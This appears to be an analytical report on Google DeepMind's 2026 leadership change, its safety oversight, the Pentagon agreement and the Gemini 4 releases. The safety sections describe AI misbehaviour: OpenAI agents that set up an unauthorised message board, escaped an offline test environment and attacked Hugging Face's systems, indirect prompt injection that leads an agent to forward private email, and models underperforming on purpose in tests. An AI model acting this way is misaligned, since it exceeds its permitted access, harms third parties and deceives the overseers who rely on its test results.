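Three engineers at the lab told Nolan that the change shifted power from London to Mountain View. Rumours of such a shift had circulated for months, and employees described a constant "background pressure" of things moving to California. One of the engineers called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" and said many people were upset about losing both Hassabis and some of their separate identity as DeepMind.

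Tech Brew cites the technology reporter Alex Heath as saying the news hadn't shocked people inside Google, but Nolan wrote that staff in London were shocked. Employees who worked closely with Kavukcuoglu probably knew how much of the job he was already doing. Others could have known this too and still not expected Hassabis to give up the title. A former DeepMind executive now at a rival told the Financial Times that several former colleagues had called to say they were ready to look for other jobs.

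A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Mountain View. The spokesperson told Nolan that Google DeepMind remained committed to London, that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in the London office, and that the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google also described Hassabis's new job as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

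Most of this could be true even if the engineers are right. Leaders can stay in London and still have less say over Gemini. A person with direct knowledge told Cai that some of them already had less say after Hassabis reduced his involvement and Kavukcuoglu moved to headquarters. Hassabis, the only leader the spokesperson named as staying in London, no longer runs the lab. The promise of research autonomy is hard to check because Google didn't say which decisions the lab can make without Pichai's approval.

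Hassabis thought location mattered. At a book launch in London in April 2026, he argued that leadership in AI needed to be dispersed, according to Fortune (2026), and he liked having the lab's headquarters in London because it was not in America. Ahmed (2026), in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, described him as very happy to stay there. He stayed in London, but less than four months after the book launch he handed the lab to a colleague in California.

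### What moved, and when

Whether power moved depends on which kind of power one means. Some of it was never in London.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | After 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the lab | Hassabis, in London | Hassabis, in London | Kavukcuoglu, in Mountain View |
| The head's boss | Pichai, in Mountain View | Pichai, in Mountain View | Pichai, in Mountain View |
| Gemini model development | Hassabis and his deputies, in London and California | Kavukcuoglu, in Mountain View | Kavukcuoglu, in Mountain View |
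| Division of TPUs between the lab and Cloud | Google's top management | Google's top management | Google's top management |
| Researchers | London, California and elsewhere | London, California and elsewhere | London, California and elsewhere |

The clearest change in August 2026 was where the lab's head works. If a research team in London and a product team in California want the same engineers, the person who decides between them now works in California and is also responsible for getting Gemini into Google's products. Little changed above that level, since the head of the lab already reported to Pichai.

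Control of Gemini had moved to California before August 2026, and London had never had all of it. Google Brain's researchers were already in California when the project began, and Dean was one of its two original technical leads. London's share shrank when Kavukcuoglu moved in 2025, and the August change seems to have reduced it further. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led work on coding from the UK, was moving to California, according to the business site Enterprise DNA's summary of a Bloomberg report. He is only one person, but coding was where Google most needed to catch up, and its leader would now be near Kavukcuoglu and Brin.

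Borgeaud's move also casts doubt on a Pathfounders source's claim that all of Google's real AI development was already in the San Francisco Bay Area. Until August, at least one of Gemini's most important projects had a leader in Britain.

Hassabis could argue for the lab to get a larger share of Google's TPUs, but Google Cloud wanted the same chips, and its head also reported to Pichai. Presumably Pichai settled such disputes, so that power was already in California. In August, Kavukcuoglu gained formal control over how the lab divides its share between Gemini and other research. A scientist in London whose project is unrelated to Gemini now depends on him for computing power, whereas Hassabis could previously have protected the project.

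The researchers mostly stayed where they were. In April, Hassabis described a lab with thousands of researchers and an expanding London office, according to AllMind's *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brain power*. At the staff meeting on 6 August, he and Kavukcuoglu said day-to-day work at the lab would not change, three people told Cai.

A team can stay in London and still lose its freedom to choose its work. 新智元 reports that Google moved AlphaFold researchers into Gemini. A biologist reassigned this way may stay in London but works on priorities that Kavukcuoglu sets in Mountain View. Counting employees in each city would therefore probably understate how much control London has lost.

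### How independent the lab still is

Losing a chief executive in London matters partly because DeepMind's founders spent years trying to limit Google's control. According to 新智元, when they sold the company in 2014, Google agreed to set up an independent ethics board, never to use the technology for military purposes or surveillance, and to let the lab operate with considerable independence. The board met only once, and Google never published its membership.

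The talks that Alphabet ended in 2021 included a $5 billion plan for DeepMind to leave the company, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion of the money. The new board would have had three seats for DeepMind, three for Alphabet and three for independent members. If it decided by simple majority, Alphabet would have needed at least two votes besides its own to replace the chief executive. Google refused the plan because AI had become too important to Search and Cloud. DeepMind stayed in the company, so Pichai could put it under a senior vice president in 2026 without needing those votes.

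新智元 reported that a former Google executive had told the Guardian that DeepMind was no longer an independent entity and was now an ordinary division within Google. In organisational terms, this had been true since the 2023 merger. Until August, though, the lab still had a chief executive who had founded it and was sometimes willing to put research ahead of revenue. That protection depended on one person and was already weaker by 2025, when he was handing Gemini to Kavukcuoglu.

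Kavukcuoglu's two jobs are a better reason to doubt Google's promise of research autonomy than his title or the location of his office. As head of the lab, he is supposed to protect its long-term research, but as chief AI architect, he has to supply Google's other divisions with Gemini models. When the two jobs conflict, he has to represent both sides, and Pichai will judge him largely on Gemini. This gives him less reason to resist the other divisions.

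On the other hand, Kavukcuoglu has worked at the lab since 2012 and knows its research as well as almost anyone. Because Pichai and probably Brin trust him, he may also get the lab more chips and staff than Hassabis could while other executives were frustrated with Hassabis. A Google executive told Albergotti that people inside the company felt the change would speed up AI development.

That might help Gemini more than it helps the lab's other research. The lab had once encouraged employees to pursue side projects, Cai wrote, but at the meeting on 6 August its leaders made clear that the priority was regaining the lead in AI models.

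## Safety oversight, military contracts and staff relations

Later in August 2026, Google decided to move the lab's AI responsibility team, whose roughly 90 members include some of its safety testers, to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo revealed the plan in the Wall Street Journal after seeing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google scheduled the move for early September as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

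Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had already told staff on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move from the lab to Google's central management. It is unclear whether these included the responsibility team. "Nontechnical" would be a poor description of that team, since it tests whether Gemini models could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect their users, including psychologically.

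### What the responsibility team could lose

According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses the safety of various versions of a model during development and tries to give each one suitable tools and computing time, so that the results reflect what people could build with it. Testers therefore need to know what the developers are working on, or they may never design a test for a new ability.

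Members of the team expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work and worried that their own research would become less independent, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the Journal's story. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in the lab, but Google refused.

Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It said many teams across the company worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them contribute to the safety of models and products. In April 2024, Pichai had given the opposite reason for moving Responsible AI teams into the lab: "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Both arguments are reasonable, but in 2026 Google moved the testers further from the developers to bring them closer to other reviewers.

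Global affairs already included people who do related work. Google's Responsible Innovation group once checked more than 500 of the company's projects in a year, including the chatbot Bard, against its AI principles. Google later moved 90% of the group to the trust and safety team within global affairs, and the group's founder, Jen Gennai, left, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Employees also questioned the company's commitment to responsible AI at the time.

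The move could make the testers more or less independent. In the lab, they worked under Kavukcuoglu, whose main task is to deliver better Gemini models quickly, so they may find it easier to report bad news about a model from outside the lab. But global affairs represents Google to governments, and its managers might not welcome evidence that a Gemini model could help someone build a weapon. The loss of access seems the more serious risk, because it would weaken the tests whichever division the team belonged to.

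### The safety researchers who stayed

The lab also employs technical researchers who look for ways to make models safer. In 2024, Google DeepMind brought much of this work together in an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. The organisation included a new AGI safety team and an existing group, Scalable Alignment, according to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*. Anca Dragan led the organisation. She had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo and also ran a safety laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley.

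Dragan was still writing publicly about Google's model safety in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach for a new model. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of frontier AI research, so the technical safety researchers who remain in the lab ultimately work under him, as they once did under Hassabis. They compete with the teams building Gemini for the computing power he allocates.

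### What Google requires before a release

Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, less than four months before Kavukcuoglu took over. Before releasing a new frontier model externally, staff check whether it has reached any "critical capability level", an ability that could lead to severe harm if Google did nothing to prevent it. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels in two areas, for significant but not severe harm.

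| Risk | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | The model helps them enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattack | None | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
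| Harmful manipulation | None | The model can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high, adding to the expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research and misalignment | The model can get round basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | The model has substantially sped up AI progress or, at a higher level, can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

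An accident at OpenAI showed why the tracked level for misalignment matters. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, OpenAI reported in August that 1,200 of its AI agents had set up a message board when they couldn't complete a task, although it had not enabled communication between them. Some broke out of a test environment that had no internet access and posted the method on the board. About 700 agents then attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without human instruction.

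When a Google model reaches one of the levels, staff develop safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it or verifying who its users are. They then test the safeguards, partly by trying to defeat them, and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level they must add a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. Google may release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted that risk. In the research and misalignment category, high-risk uses inside Google need the same approval.

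Google has some discretion under these rules. It can let a small number of trusted testers use a model before the full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk. A later version needs a new assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

Google may also take its competitors' models into account. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can make approval easier for a company that is behind, as Google was in August 2026. If several companies reason this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

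### Who signs off

Google doesn't say in the framework who belongs to the governance function. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security standard but called the governance section thin. It also criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

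According to an undated Google DeepMind job advertisement, the successful applicant would often present project assessments to a "responsibility and safety council" and discuss them with senior executives. This council may be the governance function or part of it, but neither document links the two.

It isn't clear how much power Kavukcuoglu has over model releases. Cai reported that he has the final say on the lab's major decisions, but under the framework he can't release a model until the governance function accepts the risk. If he sits on that body or appoints its members, this rule limits him much less than it appears to.

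The change of leadership doesn't seem to have altered the written process. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses critical and tracked levels separately and includes a section on independent outside testing. But the framework doesn't name the people who approve a release, so Google could replace them without revising it. The transfer to global affairs could also affect decisions even if the rules stay the same, since the staff who supply some of the evidence would no longer work for the lab.

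Kavukcuoglu's own statement on the subject in August was a brief promise to staff that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change. In the part of the message that Axios printed, he didn't say what he would do if a safety concern threatened to delay a model. His promise is also hard to test, because Google had already changed its position on what responsible AI excluded.

### From the weapons pledge to the Pentagon agreement

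In 2018, after employees protested against a defence contract called Project Maven, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed this language in February 2025, and Nolan reported that many engineers felt the company was going back on its ethical assurances. The change was a bigger reversal for DeepMind's longest-serving employees, because Google had reportedly agreed when it bought the company in 2014 that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military purposes.

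Staff also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing agreement worth roughly $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon made with the Israeli government in 2021. In April 2026, Google agreed to supply Gemini for the US Department of Defense's classified networks, where the department may use it for any lawful government work.

More than 580 Google employees, some of them senior researchers at the lab, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were concerned about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The contract contained some restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the lab, publicly called them "meaningless weasel words" and said he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the lab over the decision. A restriction to lawful uses does little to reassure such critics, since US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons outright. Secrecy adds to their concerns,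 because most Google employees can't see what the military does with a model on a classified network.

Google had commercial and political reasons to sign. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google could have expected at least some pressure of this kind if it had insisted on the limits in its old principles.

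The safety framework was little help to the protesters. It defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", meaning hostile groups or individuals such as criminals and foreign hackers, and a government customer acting within the law doesn't obviously fit that definition. The natural place for a rule about military customers was Google's AI principles, but Google had removed the relevant rule 14 months earlier.

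Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, resigned in June over the agreement. Turner wrote publicly that months of internal advocacy had achieved nothing, including an attempt to win the support of Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Axios reported that several employees had publicly cited the agreement as their reason for resigning. Nolan wrote that many other employees barely noticed the deal. Far fewer people seem to have resigned over the agreement than left for rival labs, but people who leave over military work may be hard to win back with bonuses or more computing power.

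Kavukcuoglu was chief technology officer when Google made the agreement, and neither Nolan nor Axios reports that he had any part in it. The protesters addressed their letter to Pichai. As head of the lab, however, Kavukcuoglu is responsible for the models the Pentagon uses and has to retain researchers who object to that use. Nolan wrote that the reorganisation seemed to remove a layer between the lab and a parent company increasingly interested in selling AI to businesses and governments.

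### The union bid in London

The Pentagon agreement added to existing grievances and led a group of the lab's London employees to begin trying to unionise in May 2026. They hoped to regain some influence over the company. Nolan described the effort as the first formal attempt to unionise at a frontier AI lab and traced it to the removal of the weapons pledge.

A union needs recognition before it can negotiate for employees. Google refused to grant this voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, a public body that helps British employers and workers settle disputes. A person familiar with the situation told Nolan that the two sides soon disagreed about the bargaining unit, the group of employees the union would represent. A wider unit would let the union represent more employees but could make it harder to show majority support. The reorganisation may complicate the question further if any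 of the people moving to global affairs work in London, because they would no longer belong to the lab.

If talks fail, a union in Britain can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to order the employer to recognise it. Recognition ordered this way covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. The London staff could therefore win recognition and still have no right to negotiate over Pentagon contracts. They would have to rely on collective pressure, which may be considerable when rivals are eager to hire them.

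In the latest known development in the dispute, a Google spokesperson said on 10 August, five days after Kavukcuoglu's appointment, that the union process was still at an early stage and that the company would continue to negotiate in good faith. Employees worried that American leadership might be less accommodating in the talks. Kavukcuoglu is familiar to them, having worked at the lab in London for more than a decade before he moved to California, but he reports to Pichai, who received the protesters' letter.

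## Gemini 4 and the first four months of releases

Google skipped Gemini 3.5 Pro and introduced four Gemini 4 models between 30 September and 18 November 2026. The models put Google back among the leaders on two independent indexes. Kavukcuoglu announced all four, but Google had begun training Gemini 4 before he took charge of the lab.

### What became of Gemini 3.5 Pro

On 22 July, two weeks before the appointment, Google said that partners were testing the overdue Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to 观点新媒体's *谷歌推出三款低成本Gemini模型 旗舰3.5 Pro延期未发* (2026). The model also appeared that month on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, but it disappeared after 30 minutes, and one user had time for only a single test.

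By 11 August the analysis firm SemiAnalysis had reported that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). SemiAnalysis placed Google eighth among AI developers on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and the best Chinese open models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cited reports that Google had scrapped and rebuilt 3.5 Pro's base because the model struggled with coding. If so, post-training could not fix the problem, and Google had to repeat the most expensive stage of the work.

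Kavukcuoglu said in September that after Gemini 3 and 3.1, Google had taken a small step back from the Pro model and concentrated on Flash, because the most important thing was to learn as fast as possible. The strategy makes sense, since a team can train a small model sooner and try more ideas on it. But his account makes the change sound more deliberate than it probably was. Google kept adjusting and testing 3.5 Pro into July, so it seems to have given up on the model only after trying hard to finish it.

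He said the priority was now Gemini 4 but wouldn't say whether Google had formally cancelled 3.5 Pro. A week later, The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) described 3.5 Pro as cancelled.

### The September interview

Kavukcuoglu made these remarks on 23 September at a San Francisco summit held by the technology news site The Information, whose founder, Jessica Lessin, interviewed him on stage. The site billed the recording as *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*. IT之家's *谷歌确认新一代旗舰模型Gemini 4即将推出，有望不用等到年底* (2026) gives a detailed account.

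He said that Gemini 4 was in early post-training and that he hoped to release it well before the end of the year. Google engineers were already using it in Antigravity while work continued on safeguards and safety tests. Because the results were encouraging, the plan was to release an early post-trained version as soon as possible and then improve it quickly.

Google had held 3.5 Pro back while it tried to bring the model up to standard. Releasing an early version gets a model to customers sooner and lets the lab see where the model fails in real use. But customers then build on something that will soon change, and safety staff have less time before each release.

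Google was under pressure to move quickly. *Google revela nuevas pistas sobre cuándo llega Gemini 4* (Erard, 2026) noted that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 that same week and that OpenAI had recently added two smaller models, Sol and Luna, to its GPT-6 family. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described Google as having fallen behind both companies. When asked about this, Kavukcuoglu said he had complete confidence in his team and that Google would always be at the frontier, though the August rankings didn't support the second claim.

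Kavukcuoglu also avoided the question of whether the industry had reached AGI, saying a better question was whether anyone could build agents that people can trust. Seven weeks earlier, Hassabis had told staff that AGI felt close. The contrast fits their new jobs, since Hassabis now works on how AGI will affect society and Kavukcuoglu has to sell agents to businesses.

### From Argon to Neon

Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the first Gemini 4 model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, a week after the interview. He announced its general release on 13 October in a second post with the same main title.

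| Model | Announced | Purpose, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September for selected testers, 13 October for general use | Real-world coding, office work and cyber defence |
| Carbon | 28 October for selected cyber defenders, 10 November for general use | Cybersecurity and long tasks |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | Fast, cheap work by agents and everyday tasks |
| Neon | 18 November | Complex coding and analysis at a lower cost |

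Google replaced the labels Pro and Flash with the names of chemical elements, whose order does not indicate the models' ability. Google called Carbon its strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and ranks Neon, a heavier element, between Hydrogen and Carbon. Kavukcuoglu also signed the three November posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*.

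Argon can write up to 1 million tokens in one response, compared with 64,000 for earlier Gemini models. The higher limit helps a coding agent keep track of its progress through a long job.

*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, gives Argon's introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At these prices, an agent that read 2 million tokens and wrote 100,000 would cost $4 + $1 = $5. But agents reread much of the same material at every step, and Google charges 95% less for cached input. If 1.8 million of the input tokens were cached, the job would cost $0.40 + $0.18 + $1.00 = $1.58. Google planned to double the basic prices after 30 November.

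On the day of general release, developers could use Argon through AI Studio, and paying subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode in Search.

By 2 December the lab had also released Gemini Decision 1, a decision-making model that accepts audio, video and PDF files. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind included it in a list of recent launches, which 凤凰网 reported. The list also includes Managed Agents, a hosted service for developers building agents on Antigravity's software, and Omni 1.2 Flash, which edits video in response to conversation.

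Schmid's list also includes Genie 4, which generates virtual worlds that a user can explore in real time. Critics thought world models were one of the interests that had distracted Hassabis from coding. The lab was still releasing them four months after he stepped back, though much of the work on Genie 4 was probably done before August.

### How far the coding gap closed

By Albergotti's estimate, Google was about six months behind in coding in early August. The News International reported that Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a coding test. Opus 5.5 was about a week old when Google announced Argon, so Google had closed the gap on this test.

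Google's launch post compared Argon with rival models in a table of 19 results. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, found that Argon was ahead in 13 rows, tied in one and behind in five. Google had measured Argon's score in ten of them. Companies choose which tests to publish, so the table probably makes Argon look a little better than it is.

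The Vals Index, which tests models on finance, coding, legal and tax work, is better evidence because an outside company runs it. Argon took first place in October, only 1.9 points ahead of a model that Google had left out of its comparison. Neon came second in November.

TrustList's software directory page *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Carbon scored 59 in late October on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. Three weeks later, Neon scored 61 and ranked third overall, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). Surprisingly, Google considers Carbon the more powerful model. The most likely reason for Neon's higher score is that it ran at its "xhigh" setting, which lets a model reason longer before answering.

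Third place was harder to reach than it sounds. FutureSearch had pointed out in August that the index lists each reasoning setting separately, so several versions of one Anthropic or OpenAI model can fill the top places. It thought Gemini 4 would need to be the best or second-best underlying model in the world to reach the top five. Whether or not the index still listed settings separately in November, at most two other developers can have been ahead of Google, compared with seven in SemiAnalysis's August ranking.

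Neon's other results were strongest on office work done by agents. Google reported that Neon led tests of legal research and tax work, and that it came first on AutomationBench, a test by the automation company Zapier, with 56.3%. That score suggests that even the best agents still failed many of the test's tasks.

Google's own engineers who used Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35% more agent-written code and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. The drop in undone changes is the more encouraging result, because extra code is of little use if it breaks things. The Chrome team used Argon to separate the browser's core handling of web pages from an old folder of about 6 million lines of code, and finished months of work in weeks.

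These are Google's reports about its own product, but together with the outside rankings they make a good case that it had closed most of the coding gap by November. It didn't have a clear lead. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the October release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies also kept releasing models. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came out within days of Argon's announcement.

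### Safety tests and early access

Google gave Argon and Carbon first to people who protect computer systems. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* (Kitson, 2026) explains that they got access through the Fairwind Program, a restricted scheme that Google DeepMind and Google Cloud run together. A model that can find a security flaw and work out how to exploit it is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Early access gives defenders a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help.

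The head start was short, because Google opened both models to the public 13 days after announcing them and many organisations take longer than that to install a fix. Google did extend Fairwind to hundreds more partners in October, and it released a cyber version of Neon under tighter restrictions than the ordinary one.

Google also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing for Carbon. In Google's own security tests, run without the usual safeguards, Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, 71.0% on CWE-bench and 54.8% on ExploitGym. Results without safeguards are the ones that matter for judging danger because they show what someone could do with the model after getting past its refusals.

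Google reported a more reassuring result for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that an agent will read and obey them. An agent with access to a user's email might, for example, forward private messages to a stranger. None of the attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against Carbon. This result is relevant to Kavukcuoglu's question about trustworthy agents, although attackers can invent methods that the benchmark doesn't include.

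In its safety report on Argon, Google said the model had not significantly accelerated the whole process of developing AI, the kind of effect that the company's safety framework treats as critical. It also reported that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved. For example, Google said in its launch announcement that Argon had helped make Gemma 4 E2B, one of the company's small open models, run 2.85 times as fast.

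The report also covers deliberate underperformance, in which a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability. This would make the other results less trustworthy, and it becomes a bigger concern as models get better at telling tests from real use.

Argon's general release came only 20 days after Kavukcuoglu said Gemini 4 was in early post-training. Google's staff also test models during development, so they would already have done some of the work, but they had to assess an unusually rapid series of models just after the planned transfer of the responsibility team out of the lab.

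### Who gets the chips

The Financial Times reported on 29 November that being both head of the lab and chief AI architect helped Kavukcuoglu settle disputes over TPUs. According to 凤凰网's summary, holding both posts lets him coordinate better with the teams responsible for chips, cloud services and Google's main products.

A dispute of this kind might begin when Search wants chips to answer more questions with Gemini while the lab wants the same chips to train the next model. Kavukcuoglu is now responsible for both sides, so he can look for a compromise before anyone takes the problem to Pichai. For instance, he could offer Search a model that needs less computing power and use the chips this frees for training.

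Google's range of models makes such compromises easier. A task on Neon costs 32% less than on Carbon at the default setting. If the difference in cost reflects the computing power used, the same chips can do about 47% more tasks with Neon. Hydrogen is meant for work that needs neither Neon nor Carbon.

Google Cloud, which wants the same chips, still doesn't report to Kavukcuoglu. 凤凰网's summary gives no figures for how the chips are divided and no example of a dispute he settled. The summary is better evidence that his position is useful than that the lab has gained chips since August.

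### How much credit Kavukcuoglu deserves

Google had started pretraining Gemini 4 by 22 July, when Hassabis was still chief executive. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals had not yet left and probably influenced the model's design. Google had also formed its new coding team under Sebastian Borgeaud before the leadership change. Because these decisions came before the August appointment, it is hard to credit the appointment with Gemini 4.

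The appointment could have affected Gemini 4's post-training, safeguards and release plan, which all came at least partly after 5 August. But Kavukcuoglu had been supervising model development for more than a year by then, and he would probably have directed much of this work even if Hassabis had kept his title.

Kavukcuoglu deserves a large share of the credit for Gemini 4, but his promotion alone can't explain the difference between it and 3.5 Pro, because he was also supervising model development during the work on 3.5 Pro. A larger base model and lessons from the failure of 3.5 Pro are at least as likely to explain it. 凤凰网 also cautioned against crediting the recent releases directly to the change of leadership.

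The best argument that the appointment had an effect is the speed of Google's releases. Artificial Analysis wrote in November that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". With fewer senior people able to object, Kavukcuoglu may have found it easier to release models. But Google was already releasing Flash models quickly before August, and the model that had been delayed was its most capable one.

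Few specific decisions since August are demonstrably Kavukcuoglu's. He alone signed the Gemini 4 announcements, whereas Pichai and Hassabis had signed the Gemini 3 announcement with him, but this doesn't show that he made the decisions behind Gemini 4. The decision to abandon 3.5 Pro may have come just before or just after he took over. Google was already giving security models to defenders first in July, when it limited 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners.

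The clearest case is the decision to release an early version of Gemini 4 and improve it afterwards. Kavukcuoglu, who as head of the lab had the final say on its major decisions, described this plan publicly, and Google followed it. Argon appeared a week later, and Google had a stronger model ready within another month.
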